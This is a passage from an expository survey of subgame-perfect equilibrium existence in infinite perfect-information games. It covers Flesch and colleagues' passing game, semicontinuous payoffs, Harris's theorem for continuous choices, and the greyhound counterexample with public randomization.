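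Vieille and Solan prove that an ε-SPE exists in all games of this kind, even if an attempt to stop succeeds only with some probability. They also show that pure strategies suffice except in degenerate cases, which must include this example.

### A game without even an approximate equilibrium

Bob's threat in the stopping game is cheap because a single unlucky draw carries it out. Flesch and colleagues change the rules so that Bob can punish Alice only by doing something forever. In each period, the player who has the move either keeps it for the next period or passes it to the other player. The payoffs are the same three pairs as before:

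| | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps the move forever from some period on | −1 | 2 |
| Bob keeps the move forever from some period on | −2 | 1 |
| The move changes hands infinitely often | 0 | 0 |

They prove by contradiction that this passing game has no ε-SPE for any ε below 1/7, even if players can use lotteries.

Bob can guarantee himself at least 1 by keeping the move whenever he has it. If he gets the move again, he keeps it forever and receives 1, and otherwise Alice keeps it forever and he receives 2. The assumed ε-SPE must therefore give him at least 1 − ε in every subgame.

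Suppose that, at some history where Alice has the move, she will eventually keep it forever with probability at most ε. That outcome contributes at most 2ε to Bob's expected payoff, so for him to get 1 − ε, he must end up keeping the move forever with probability at least 1 − 3ε. Alice's payoff is then at most −2(1 − 3ε) = −2 + 6ε. She could get −1 by keeping the move from now on, a gain of at least 1 − 6ε, which exceeds ε when ε is below 1/7. This contradicts the assumed ε-SPE, so whenever Alice has the move, she will end up keeping it forever with probability greater than ε.

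It follows that the move stops changing hands with probability 1. Lévy's zero-one law implies that, with probability 1, as moves accumulate, the conditional probability of an event given the moves so far tends to 1 if the event happens and to 0 if it does not. If the move kept changing hands, Alice would have it infinitely often, and each time the conditional probability that it eventually stops doing so would be greater than ε, so that probability could not tend to 0.

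Every expected payoff pair is therefore an average of (−1, 2) and (−2, 1), so Bob's expected payoff is always 3 more than Alice's. When Alice has the move, she can guarantee −1, so she gets at least −1 − ε and Bob gets at least 2 − ε. When Bob has the move, he can pass it and get at least 2 − ε, so his plan must give him at least 2 − 2ε.

Bob's expected payoff is 2 minus the probability that he ends up keeping the move forever. That probability is therefore at most 2ε whenever he has the move. If it were positive at any history, then by the zero-one law it would come close to 1 at some later history where Bob has the move, contradicting this bound. So the probability is zero, and whenever Bob receives the move, he eventually passes it back with probability 1.

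Alice can therefore gain by passing the move every time she has it. The move then changes hands forever and she gets 0. Under the assumed ε-SPE, the move settles with Alice with probability 1, so she gets −1. Her gain of 1 is more than ε, which contradicts the assumption.

The game does have a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, as Mertens and Neyman's theorem would lead us to expect. If Alice has the move first, she keeps it forever, and Bob plans to keep it forever if he ever gets it. Passing would give Alice −2 instead of −1. But if she did pass, Bob would get 1 by keeping the move and 2 by passing it back, so his threat is not credible.

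### Judging every action in a lottery

In the stopping game, Bob's lottery includes an action he would regret. If the draw selects stopping, he gets 1 by stopping and 2 by continuing. The definition of an ε-SPE allows this because it uses Bob's expected loss before the draw, which is only ε.

Flesch and colleagues propose a stricter concept, the strong ε-SPE, in which every action that a player might draw, followed by the rest of that player's plan, must give a payoff within ε of the best available at that history. The stopping game has no strong ε-SPE for ε below 1/7. The argument for the passing game applies with "stops" in place of "keeps the move forever", so in any ε-SPE, Bob expects at least 2 − ε from continuing. Stopping gives him 1, so in a strong ε-SPE he must never stop. But then Alice can continue forever and get 0.

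This also rules out an exact SPE in mixed actions. In an exact SPE, every action a player might draw is optimal, so the profile would also be a strong ε-SPE for every ε.

The strong version checks each action separately, so a sequence of acceptable actions can still be a bad plan. In a game like Ray's, a single player repeatedly chooses L or R, and gets 1 if they choose L infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Tossing a fair coin each time gives L infinitely often with probability 1, and no single R changes the payoff, so this strategy passes the strong test with ε = 0. Yet a player who always chose R would get 0, even though each choice would be acceptable.

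Another refinement lets the tolerance vary with the history, so players might accept only smaller losses as the game goes on. Flesch and Predtetchinski prove in *On refinements of subgame perfect epsilon-equilibrium* that such equilibria exist for every positive tolerance rule if payoffs are bounded and continuous.

### Payoffs that jump in only one direction

A payoff function is continuous at a complete history if later moves can change the payoff only slightly once play has followed that history for long enough. Continuity at every complete history is equivalent to continuity at infinity when each history has finitely many available actions, but it is weaker when there are infinitely many. For example, a player could use the first move to choose which period will decide the payoff. The payoff is then settled at some point along every complete history, but no fixed horizon is long enough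 for all of them.

The following table, adapted from Le Roux and Pauly, covers games with bounded payoffs, finitely many players and finitely many actions at each history. "Yes" means every game in the class has such an equilibrium, and "no" means at least one does not.

| Payoffs | Nash equilibrium | ε-SPE | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Upper semicontinuous | Yes | Yes | No |
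| Lower semicontinuous | No | Yes | No |
| Borel, two-player zero-sum | No | Yes | No |
| Borel | No | No | No |

Lower semicontinuous payoffs never jump up in the limit, and the one-shot deviation principle holds for them. They can still drop in the limit, as in the game that pays 1 − 1/t, which is why the table has two "no" entries in that row. *Perfect-Information Games with Lower-Semicontinuous Payoffs* (Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues, 2010) proves that a pure ε-SPE always exists when such payoffs are bounded. Deviating infinitely often is then at most slightly better than deviating a large but finite number of times.

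Mashiah-Yaakovi and Solan give a proof for two players that shows where credible punishments come from. They first round the payoffs to finitely many values. For each history h, let α(h) be the payoff that the player who moves at h could guarantee against an opponent who only wants to minimize it. They delete every continuation that gives a player less than α at some history where that player moves. Because the opponent can no longer use the deleted continuations, the player at h can count on more, so they raise α(h) to the payoff from the best action, judging each action by the worst continuation that remains after it. With higher values of α, they can delete more continuations, which can raise α again.

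This process may have to continue beyond any finite number of rounds. The hard part of the proof is showing that some continuation always survives. Once α stops changing, the players can respond to any deviation at h with a surviving continuation that gives the deviator at most α(h). This punishment is credible because it also gives each player at least α at every later history where that player moves.

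Upper semicontinuous payoffs may jump up in the limit but never drop. Purves and Sudderth (2011) prove in *Perfect Information Games with Upper Semicontinuous Payoffs* that bounded payoffs of this kind also guarantee a pure ε-SPE. Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues (2013) explain in *Subgame-perfection in free transition games* that upper semicontinuity reverses the comparison between deviations, so a large but finite number of deviations is at most slightly better than infinitely many.

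Le Roux and Pauly use another stopping game to show that an exact SPE may still not exist. Alice and Bob take turns, starting with Alice, and each player's turns are numbered n = 0, 1, 2, …. If Alice stops at her turn n, both get 1/2ⁿ. If Bob stops at his turn n, Alice gets 0 and Bob gets a quarter of 1/2ⁿ. If nobody ever stops, Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 0.

In an SPE, no subgame could lead to endless play, because Bob would prefer to stop and get something. Alice would therefore stop at every turn, since waiting for a later stop would at least halve her payoff. Bob would then always continue, because he gets twice as much when Alice stops next as when he stops himself. But then Alice could get 2 by continuing forever.

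Bob gains less by stopping as the game goes on, so the contradiction disappears if we allow players to pass up small gains. For ε = 0.01, suppose both players always continue from Alice's turn 5 onward. Bob could gain at most 1/128 by stopping there, which is less than ε. Backward induction then gives the earlier moves, and Alice stops at her first turn.

In Vieille and Solan's stopping game, as the stop moves further into the future, Alice's payoff jumps up to 0 in the limit while Bob's drops to 0, so neither theorem applies. Flesch and Predtetchinski (2016), in *Subgame-Perfect ε-Equilibria in Perfect Information Games with Common Preferences at the Limit*, prove that a pure ε-SPE exists for bounded payoffs under the condition in their title. This result extends and unifies the two semicontinuous cases. The stopping game cannot satisfy the condition, since it has no pure ε-SPE for small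 ε.

A near-equilibrium may exist even if payoffs jump in opposite directions. In the free transition games of Flesch and colleagues, the active player either ends the game or makes another player active. Payoffs depend on who ends the game, and everyone gets 0 if nobody does. They give the example of friends who want to spend an evening together, each of whom can organize it or ask someone else to.

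If no payoff is negative, an exact SPE in pure strategies exists. With negative payoffs, a player may refuse to end the game unless the others can threaten something worse. Flesch and colleagues show how to build such threats from actions played with very small probability, and prove that an ε-SPE always exists. In this ε-SPE, the active player either takes one prescribed action or randomizes between two, playing one of them with arbitrarily small probability. Vieille and Solan's example is a two-player game of this kind.

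### Few discontinuities, or simple outcome sets

The two Alice-and-Bob games also differ in where their payoffs are discontinuous. In the stopping game, payoffs are discontinuous only at the history where both players continue forever. In the passing game, they are discontinuous at every complete history, since any finite record of moves could still lead to any of the three results.

Flesch and Predtetchinski (2015), in *Subgame-perfect ε-equilibria in perfect information games with sigma-discrete discontinuities*, prove that an ε-SPE exists if payoffs are bounded and discontinuous at only countably many complete histories. (If players have uncountably many actions, the condition becomes that the set of discontinuities is a countable union of discrete sets.)

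The proof reduces the general case to stopping games. It first rounds the payoffs to finitely many values. A history is bad if, for some ε, its subgame has no ε-SPE. Every bad history has a bad successor, so if any history is bad, some complete history stays bad forever. Payoffs must be discontinuous at such a complete history, because otherwise the rounded payoffs would become constant after finitely many moves and any plan would be an equilibrium from there on. The complete histories that stay bad forever therefore form a countable set. This set is also closed, and every nonempty closed countable set of complete histories has an isolated member, meaning that by some point all other members have diverged from it.

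Beyond that point, any departure from the isolated history leads to a subgame with an ε-SPE, so we can replace each of those subgames with the payoffs from one of its ε-SPEs. The active player then chooses between staying on the history and leaving it for the best of these payoffs, which is a stopping game. Stopping games with finitely many payoff values have an ε-SPE, sometimes with a small random threat like Bob's, and this contradicts the assumption that the history was bad.

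A partial converse also holds. For any uncountable set of complete histories, there is a two-player game with payoffs that are continuous outside the set but with no ε-SPE for small ε. The construction places a copy of the passing game inside the set. A player who leaves the copy gets −10 and the other gets 5, so neither wants to leave.

An ε-SPE can exist even when payoffs are discontinuous at uncountably many infinite histories. For example, a free transition game with three players has an ε-SPE, although its payoffs are usually discontinuous at every infinite history. There are uncountably many of these histories because each player always has two others to name.

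Le Roux instead restricts which sets of histories can lead to each outcome, and studies which preferences then guarantee an exact SPE in pure strategies. He requires each set to belong to the difference hierarchy, which contains the sets we can build from open sets by repeatedly subtracting one from another. If there are countably many actions, a set belongs to the hierarchy exactly when we can write it both as a countable union of closed sets and as a countable intersection of open ones. The stopping game meets this condition because its outcome sets are all open or closed. The passing game violates it because, for example, the histories in which the move changes hands infinitely often form a countable intersection of open sets but not a countable union of closed ones.

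Suppose there are finitely many players and outcomes, and no player is indifferent between two outcomes. Le Roux proves that every game with outcome sets of this kind has an SPE exactly when the preferences avoid one pattern. In that pattern, one player prefers x to y and y to z, while another prefers y to z and z to x. The stopping game has this pattern, with x as endless play, y as Alice stopping and z as Bob stopping.

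If the pattern is absent, the outcomes fall into tiers. All players rank the tiers in the same order, and any two players rank the outcomes within a tier either identically or in exactly opposite order. The players therefore all want to reach the highest tier they can, and conflict within a tier resembles a zero-sum game between two teams. If players may be indifferent between outcomes, the result still holds for two players but not for three.

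In games where each player either wins or loses, no player can strictly rank three outcomes, so the pattern cannot occur. According to Mashiah-Yaakovi and Solan, Michael Ummels proved in 2005 that these games have an exact SPE. He finds every history from which a player can force a win, fixes that player's winning strategy there, and then looks for new winning positions in the game that remains.

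### Undecided cases

Nobody has settled whether an ε-SPE always exists for many payoff functions that neither these theorems nor the counterexamples cover. In 2013, Flesch and colleagues wrote that it was an open problem which classes of perfect-information games always have one, and the later results on discontinuities and common preferences at the limit solve only part of that problem. The passing game also does not apply to some natural classes of games. Flesch and colleagues point out that it cannot be written as a game with finitely many states in which players maximize their long-run average payoff, although the stopping game can.

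More recent work does not close the gap. *Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (2022) studies ε-Nash equilibria in games with simultaneous moves, without requiring subgame perfection. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026), a thesis on games in which players move along the edges of a graph, notes that Nash equilibria exist in every class of games it studies, but some of these games have no SPE.

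Le Roux and Pauly show that continuous payoffs still guarantee an SPE when there are countably many players and finitely many actions. Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues (2010) give a game with countably many players and lower semicontinuous payoffs that has no ε-SPE. Le Roux and Pauly leave the upper semicontinuous case open. They decline to guess the answer because the result for lower semicontinuous payoffs changes when the number of players becomes infinite.

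Flesch and Predtetchinski leave open whether games with countably many discontinuities still always have an ε-SPE when there are infinitely many players. They conjecture that one exists at least if infinitely many players move in every complete history. Each player could then randomize slightly between two actions at their first turn, and these infinitely many lotteries would make play avoid any given countable set of histories with probability 1.

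## Continuous choices when players move one at a time

Backward induction can fail with continuous choices even in short games. *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (2021) notes that a game with infinitely many options may have no SPE even if every play ends after finitely many moves. The game of choosing a number below 1 has no SPE because there is no largest number to choose, but a later player's indifference can also prevent an SPE from existing.

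### How a tie can remove the best choice

Player 1 chooses a number *a* from 0 to 1, inclusive. Player 2 sees *a* and then picks L or R. If player 2 picks L, player 1 gets *a* and player 2 gets 0. If player 2 picks R, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets *a* − ½.

Player 2 picks L if a is below ½ and R if a is above ½, so player 1's payoff rises with a until ½ and is 0 beyond it. At a = ½, player 2 gets 0 from either action. If player 2 picks L there, player 1's best choice is a = ½, which gives ½. If player 2 picks R there, player 1 gets 0 at ½ but 0.49 from choosing 0.49 and 0.499 from choosing 0.499, so player 1 has no best choice. The same is true if player 2 randomizes at ½ and picks L with probability p < 1. Player 1 then expects p/2 from choosing ½, and some smaller number gives more.

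The game therefore has an SPE, but player 2 must break the tie by choosing L. Backward induction can select R instead, in which case it fails at the next step.

Rubinstein's bargaining game depends on a tie in the same way. Each responder accepts an offer that is worth exactly as much as refusing. If responders accepted only better offers, the proposer would have no best offer, because a slightly lower one would always be accepted too.

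Breaking each tie in favor of whoever moved just before fixes this in the two-player example, but it can fail with three players. Suppose that after player 1 chooses a, player 2 either stops the game or passes the move to player 3, who picks L or R.

| After player 1 chooses a | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 stops | a | ½ | 0 |
| Player 2 passes, player 3 picks L | 0 | 0 | 0 |
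| Player 2 passes, player 3 picks R | 0 | 1 | a − ½ |

Player 3 would pick L if a < ½ and R if a > ½, so player 2 stops in the first case and passes in the second. Player 1's payoff is again a when a < ½ and 0 when a > ½, so player 1 has a best choice only if player 2 stops at a = ½. Player 2 stops there only if player 3, who is indifferent at that point, plans to pick L with probability at least one half. But L is worse than R for player 2, so if player 3 breaks the tie in favor of player 2, who moved just before, player 1 has no best choice.

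### Keeping every continuation

The solution is to keep all equilibria of each subgame and choose among them later. In the two-player example, the equilibrium payoff correspondence is as follows.

| Player 1's choice | Equilibrium payoff pairs in the subgame |
|---|---|
| a below ½ | (a, 0) |
| a = ½ | every pair (x, 0) with x from 0 to ½ |
| a above ½ | (0, a − ½) |

At a = ½ there are many pairs because player 2 may use any lottery over L and R. If player 2 must use a pure action, only (½, 0) and (0, 0) remain.

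This correspondence is upper hemicontinuous, which means that limits of equilibrium payoffs along converging histories are equilibrium payoffs at the limit history. As a rises to ½, the payoffs converge to (½, 0), and as a falls to ½, they converge to (0, 0). The set of equilibrium payoffs at a = ½ contains both pairs. If we had committed to R at the tie, the set would not contain (½, 0), the limit from below.

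Upper hemicontinuity guarantees a best choice for a single mover. The combinations of a choice by player 1 and an equilibrium continuation after it form a compact set, meaning that every sequence in the set has a limit point in it, so player 1's payoff has a maximum on the set. One equilibrium has player 1 make the choice that gives this maximum and the later players follow the continuation paired with it. After any other choice, the later players can follow any equilibrium continuation, since none gives player 1 more.

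To see why the property holds in general, take choices aₙ that converge to a, and suppose that player 2's optimal responses bₙ converge to b. If b were not optimal after a, some available response b′ would be better. Suppose also that responses close to b′ are available after choices close to a. Because payoffs are continuous, one of these responses would be better than bₙ for large n, so bₙ would not be optimal, a contradiction. Harris (1990) uses this argument in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Games with Simultaneous Moves* to explain why action sets must vary continuously. According to He and Sun, some form of upper hemicontinuity is the key to the existence proofs for games with continuous choices.

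### Harris's theorem

Harris (1985), in *Existence and Characterization of Perfect Equilibrium in Games of Perfect Information*, proved a general theorem under these assumptions:

- The game has perfect information.
- There are no chance moves. (Luttmer and Mariotti showed in 2003 that these can destroy existence.)
- Every player chooses from a compact set of actions, which varies continuously with the history.
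- Every player's payoff is a continuous function of the complete history.

Such a game has an SPE in pure strategies, whether its horizon is finite or infinite. A path is the sequence of moves that results from a given history if everyone follows their strategies. The proof first works backward to find the equilibrium paths, then forward to build strategies that produce one of them.

At the last stage, the equilibrium paths are simply the mover's optimal actions. Now take an earlier history h where player i moves, and suppose we know the equilibrium paths after every possible move x. Let m(x) be the lowest payoff that any of these paths gives player i. A path that begins with move a and continues along an equilibrium path q is an equilibrium path from h exactly when

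uᵢ(h, a, q) ≥ m(x) for every available move x.

The comparison uses the lowest payoff because the other players can respond to a deviation with the equilibrium that is worst for the deviator.

At least one path always meets this condition. Let v be the least upper bound of m(x), and take a sequence of moves for which m(x) approaches v, each followed by its worst continuation. Some subsequence of these paths converges by compactness. Its limit is a move followed by an equilibrium continuation, by upper hemicontinuity, and gives player i exactly v, by continuity. In the two-player example, m(a) equals a when a < ½ and 0 when a ≥ ½, so v = ½. The worst continuation after any choice gives player 1 less than ½, but the path (½, L) gives exactly ½ and is the only equilibrium path. A similar limit argument shows that the new set of paths is also upper hemicontinuous, so we can repeat the step one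 stage earlier.

In the forward part, the players start by following any equilibrium path of the whole game. If a player deviates, everyone switches to whichever equilibrium path from that point is worst for the deviator, and follows it until someone deviates again. These rules specify an action at every history, and no single deviation is profitable, so the strategies form an SPE by the one-shot deviation principle.

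In the three-player example, two paths are possible at a = ½. Player 2 can stop, because passing might lead to L and a payoff of 0, or pass, after which player 3 picks R. Player 1 has a best choice only if player 2 stops, so the forward part has player 1 choose ½, player 2 stop, and player 3 plan to pick L if player 2 passes. This threat is credible because player 3 loses nothing by carrying it out, unlike the punishments in Mertens and Neyman's construction.

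The method finds every equilibrium path, and there can be very many. Suppose player 1 chooses a number *a* and player 2 answers L or R. Player 2 always gets 0, while player 1 gets *a* after L and 0 after R. The worst continuation gives player 1 nothing after every choice, so every path is an equilibrium path. For example, player 1 might choose 0.3 because player 2 would answer 0.3 with L and any other number with R.

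Harris's 1990 proof, which covers a wider class of games, handles an infinite horizon by choosing a stage T, allowing every feasible path after it, equilibrium or not, and working backward from T as before. A larger T adds conditions, so the set of remaining paths can only shrink. Each of these sets is compact and nonempty, so at least one path belongs to all of them.

The one-shot deviation principle still applies because a continuous payoff on a compact set of histories is continuous at infinity. Rubinstein's bargaining game meets all the assumptions of Harris's theorem, so it has a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

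### Why the proof uses paths

Fudenberg and Levine's existence proof takes a limit of strategies, which works when there are finitely many actions. With continuous choices, the limit may fail to be an equilibrium. In the two-player example, suppose player 1 chooses ½ − 1/n, and player 2 responds with L to any choice below ½ and with R to any other choice. Player 1 could gain less than 1/n by deviating, so this is a 1/n-SPE. As n grows, player 1's choice converges to ½ while player 2's strategy stays the same. In the limit, player 2 therefore responds with R and player 1 gets nothing, so the limit strategies are not an equilibrium. But the paths (½ − 1/n, L) converge to (½, L), which is an equilibrium path.

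*Perfect equilibrium histories of finite and infinite horizon games* (Börgers, 1989) approximates the equilibria of an infinite game by ε-equilibria of truncated games, as Fudenberg and Levine did, but it compares the resulting histories instead of the strategies. Hellwig, Leininger, Reny and Robson (1990) gave an elementary existence proof by approximating the game with discrete games. Börgers (1991) studies the upper hemicontinuity of the correspondence of equilibrium outcomes.

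Carmona (2003), in *A Simple Proof of a Theorem by Harris*, notes that the set of equilibrium paths is compact under Harris's assumptions, while the set of equilibrium strategies typically is not. As in his result on approximate equilibria, he rounds payoffs down, here to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. As k increases, outcomes with the same rounded payoffs can come to have different ones, and the set of equilibrium paths of the rounded game shrinks. The paths that remain for every k are exactly the equilibrium paths of the original game, and compactness ensures that at least one exists.

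### Choice sets that jump

Action sets that vary continuously must satisfy two requirements. First, if histories converge and the actions available after them also converge, the limit action must be available after the limit history. Second, every action available after the limit history must be close to actions available after nearby histories. This second requirement, called lower hemicontinuity, prevents an option from appearing suddenly at the limit history.

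Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015), in *Characterizing existence of equilibrium for large extensive form games*, give an example of a game that has no SPE even though its set of outcomes is a closed square and both payoffs are continuous. Player 1 chooses a number a from 0 to 1. If a is below 1, player 1 also chooses a number b from 0 to 1, and the game ends. If a = 1, player 2 chooses b instead. Player 1 gets ab and player 2 gets 1 − b. At a = 1, player 2 would choose b = 0 and leave player 1 with nothing. At any a below 1, player 1 can choose b = 1 and get a. Player 1 therefore wants a as close to 1 as possible without reaching it, so no choice of a is best. Existence fails because player 2 has a full range of choices at a = 1 and none at any smaller a.

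A sudden change in who moves can have the same effect. In another of their examples, player 1 chooses a number a between 0 and 1, and then either player 2 or player 3 chooses a number b in the same range. Player 2 moves if a is below ½, and player 3 moves otherwise. Player 1 gets a(1 − b), player 2 wants b as low as possible, and player 3 wants it as high as possible. Player 1 therefore gets a when a is below ½ and 0 otherwise, and again has no best choice. The player choosing b is never indifferent, so no tie-breaking rule can help.

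Harris called the lower hemicontinuity assumption "curious". Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger show that their version of it is necessary. If a game tree lacks this property under a given distance between outcomes, some game on the tree has no SPE, even with continuous preferences and suitably assigned movers. The same is true if the outcomes still possible at some history do not form a closed set. Compactness is also necessary when closeness is based on a distance, because any noncompact set of outcomes then has a continuous payoff without a maximum. For the more general notions of closeness that they consider, whether compactness is necessary depends on axioms beyond standard set theory.

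These conditions are also sufficient when the set of outcomes is compact. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2016), in *Equilibrium existence for large perfect information games*, prove this with an algorithm that works the same way for finite and infinite horizons. Their theorem covers some games that Harris's does not, because it places the conditions on the set of outcomes, while Harris places them on sequences of actions.

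In one such game, player 1 can choose a number a below 1, after which player 2 picks 1, 2, 3 or 4. Player 1 can also choose a = 1 together with either "Low", which restricts player 2 to 1 and 2, or "High", which restricts player 2 to 3 and 4. If we write the game as a sequence of actions, player 2 can pick 4 after every a below 1 but not in the limit if that limit is "1 and Low", so Harris's theorem does not apply. The game still has an SPE for any continuous payoffs. We can find one by first ignoring the restrictions on player 2 and letting player 1 choose the combination of a and an optimal response by player 2 that is best for player 1. The restrictions matter only at a = 1, where player 2's best pick overall is still available after one of Low and High, and the other option just gives player 1 one more possibility to compare.

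### Measurable strategies

In the forward part of Harris's proof, we respond to each deviation by choosing one of the worst continuations for the player who deviated. We may have to do this at uncountably many histories, and nothing so far prevents the choices from varying erratically. In the game where player 2 always gets 0, player 2 could respond with L to every number in some set S and with R to all other numbers. If player 1 draws a at random from the interval, player 1's expected payoff depends on the length of S. But some sets have no well-defined length. If S is one of them, the random choice has no expected payoff, and we cannot say whether it is a profitable deviation. A measurable strategy avoids this problem because, for any ordinary set of actions, the histories at which the strategy selects an action from that set form a set with a well-defined size.

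Hellwig and Leininger (1987), in *On the existence of subgame-perfect equilibrium in infinite-action games of perfect information*, prove that an SPE in pure, measurable strategies exists when payoffs are continuous, strategy sets are compact and constraints vary continuously. Their result allows finitely or countably many players. Harris credits them with first drawing attention to measurability, but argues that his own construction can also produce measurable strategies if actions belong to compact metric spaces. The lowest payoff that a continuation can give a deviator then varies regularly enough for a standard theorem to provide a measurable choice of punishment.

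Hellwig and Leininger also consider games in which the past affects the remaining game only through certain state variables, such as firms' capital stocks. They show that equilibrium strategies can then be measurable functions of the sequence of states so far. The current state alone may not be enough, because two routes to the same state may involve deviations by different players and so require different punishments. *Markov-Perfect Equilibrium in Games of Perfect Information* (Hellwig and Leininger, 1988) takes up the separate question of equilibria in which players respond only to the current state.

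### When two players share the same tie

If two players move simultaneously, the way a later player breaks a single tie may have to satisfy both of them. Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose a number, and at one pair of numbers a later player is indifferent between L and R. L gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of (1, 0), and R gives them (0, 1). If player 1 changes their number slightly, the later player strictly prefers L, and if player 2 does so, the later player strictly prefers R. Each can therefore get almost 1 by changing their number slightly.

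If only player 1 were choosing a number, breaking the tie with L would give player 1 a best choice, and R would do the same for player 2 if only player 2 were choosing. When both choose, player 2 gains by changing their number if the tie is broken with L, and player 1 gains by doing so if it is broken with R. A lottery between L and R gives at least one of them ½ or less, and that player still gains by changing their number, so no way of breaking the tie makes this pair of numbers an equilibrium.

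The players might still have an equilibrium in which they randomize over their numbers. Harris explains that such an equilibrium always exists in a continuous two-stage game if only one player moves in the second stage. That player can choose any lottery over the actions tied for best, so the possible continuation payoffs have no gaps. A 1990 theorem by Simon and Zame then gives an equilibrium of the first stage. If two players move in the second stage, there may be gaps, such as those between the three equilibrium payoff pairs in the concert stage of Osborne's example. *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games with Almost Perfect Information* (Robson, Harris and Reny, 1995) begins with a continuous game of simultaneous moves that has no SPE, even in mixed actions.

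## Continuous choices made simultaneously, and public randomization

A continuous game in which several players move at once may have no subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE), even if the players can use mixed actions. Harris gave an example in 1990 with three stages and two players in each. It has no SPE even though every player chooses from a closed interval or from two options, earlier moves never change what is available, and all payoffs are continuous.

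### The greyhound game

Two bettors, A and B, have backed different greyhounds, C and D. In the first stage, A chooses an amount *a* and B chooses an amount *b*, each from 0 to 1. Each greyhound then receives an injection of size *a* + *b*, which changes how it feels about the race. In the second stage, the greyhounds choose their finishing times, *c* and *d*, also from 0 to 1. In the third stage, two referees, E and F, each name a winner. Players in the same stage move simultaneously, and everyone sees the moves of earlier stages.

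| Player | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Bettor A | 1 − a if both referees name C, −1 − a otherwise |
| Bettor B | 1 − b if both referees name D, −1 − b otherwise |
| Greyhound C | 2c if referee E names C, 1 − (a + b)(1 − c) if E names D |
| Greyhound D | 2d if referee E names D, 1 − (a + b)(1 − d) if E names C |
| Each referee | d for naming C, c for naming D |

Each bettor wants both referees to name the greyhound they backed, and to contribute as little as possible. Each greyhound prefers a slow race, and prefers winning to losing as long as it does not have to run too fast. A referee who names one greyhound receives the other's time, so both referees name the faster one. If the times are equal, the referees are indifferent.

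In the greyhounds' stage, let s = a + b and suppose that s is positive. A greyhound can guarantee itself at least 1 by choosing the slowest time, 1, which gives it 2 if it wins and 1 if it loses. A time below ½ gives less than 1 in either case, so neither greyhound runs that fast. No pair of pure actions is an equilibrium. If the times differed, the faster greyhound could slow down a little and still win. If they were equal and above ½, at least one greyhound would lose with probability at least ½, and it could win for certain by running slightly faster. If both were ½, a greyhound that might lose would do better with a time of 1.

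The greyhounds must therefore randomize. Let G(x) be the probability that the rival's time is at most x, and suppose that no single time has positive probability. A greyhound that chooses x wins with probability 1 − G(x), so it expects

2x(1 − G(x)) + (1 − s(1 − x))G(x).

This must be the same for every time that the greyhound might draw. A time of 1 loses for certain and gives exactly 1, so we set the expression equal to 1 and solve for G:

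G(x) = (2x − 1) / (2x − 1 + s(1 − x)), for x from ½ to 1.

The formula gives 0 at x = ½ and 1 at x = 1, as it should. If both greyhounds draw their times from this distribution, neither can gain by choosing differently, and Harris notes that this is their only equilibrium. The size of the injection affects how spread out the times are.

| Injection s | Chance of a time up to 0.51 | Up to 0.6 | Up to 0.75 | Median time |
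|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 33% | 67% | 0.667 |
| 0.01 | 80% | 98% | 99.5% | 0.502 |

As s shrinks to zero, the times converge to ½. But for any positive s, a tie has probability zero and each greyhound wins with probability ½. Both referees name the winner, so they always agree. Bettor A therefore expects ½(1 − a) + ½(−1 − a) = −a, and bettor B expects −b.

If the bettors contribute nothing, a losing greyhound gets 1 whatever its time. Each greyhound would then rather win than lose at any time above ½, so the greyhounds undercut each other until both run exactly ½, where winning and losing are worth the same. The race always ends in a tie, and the referees are indifferent. Suppose referee E names C with probability p and referee F does so with probability q. Both name C with probability pq, so bettor A expects 2pq − 1. Both name D with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), so bettor B expects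 2(1 − p)(1 − q) − 1.

With these payoffs, the bettors' stage has no equilibrium. A bettor who contributes a positive amount would do better by contributing half as much, whatever the other bettor does, so in an equilibrium both must contribute nothing. But bettor A could then get a payoff as close to 0 as they like by contributing a tiny amount, so contributing nothing is optimal for A only if 2pq − 1 is at least 0. This means that pq is at least ½, which requires both p and q to be at least ½. For bettor B, the same argument requires (1 − p)(1 − q) to be at least ½, but if p and q are at least ½, this product is at most ¼. So however the referees treat a tie, at least one bettor would do better by contributing a small amount than by contributing nothing.

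### A random signal that disappears

With any positive injection, the winner of the race is random, and both referees see which greyhound won. As the injection shrinks, the finishing times converge to ½, but each greyhound still wins half the races and the referees still agree every time. In the limit, both finishing times are ½, and the referees either both name C or both name D, each with probability ½.

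The referees cannot produce this outcome by randomizing separately. If each named C with probability ½, they would disagree half the time and each bettor's expected payoff would be −½. They can guarantee agreement only by always naming the same greyhound, which gives the other bettor −1. Myerson and Reny (2015), in *Sequential Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Types and Actions*, call this problem strategic entanglement. Later players use fine details of earlier random moves to coordinate. These details vanish in the limit, but the coordination remains, even though no strategies can generate it.

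Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, trace such failures to jumps in what players can learn. In their simplest example, Ann chooses a number from 0 to 1 while Bob chooses 0 or 1. Ann then sees only the product of the two numbers and guesses Bob's choice. She loses the number she chose, plus 1 if she guesses wrong, in which case Bob gets 1. Any positive number reveals Bob's choice and 0 reveals nothing, so Ann wants the smallest positive number, which does not exist. The game has no Nash equilibrium. It falls outside the class of games with almost perfect information, because Ann does not see Bob's move directly, but the greyhound game has the same kind of jump. The bettors can make the race random by giving up any positive amount of payoff, however small, but if they give up none, the referees see nothing random.

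A real coin solves the referees' problem. Suppose that after a tie, both referees see a fair coin toss and name C if it lands heads and D if it lands tails. They are willing to do this because they are indifferent. If the bettors contribute nothing, each now expects 0, and any bettor who contributed a positive amount would be worse off. These strategies, together with the greyhounds' strategies above, form an SPE.

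The coin has to be fair. If heads had probability r, bettor A's expected payoff would be 2r − 1 and bettor B's would be 1 − 2r, and one of these is negative unless r = ½. The coin also has to land after the bettors have moved. If they could see the result first, the bettor who was about to lose would contribute a little to get a race.

### A counterexample with two stages

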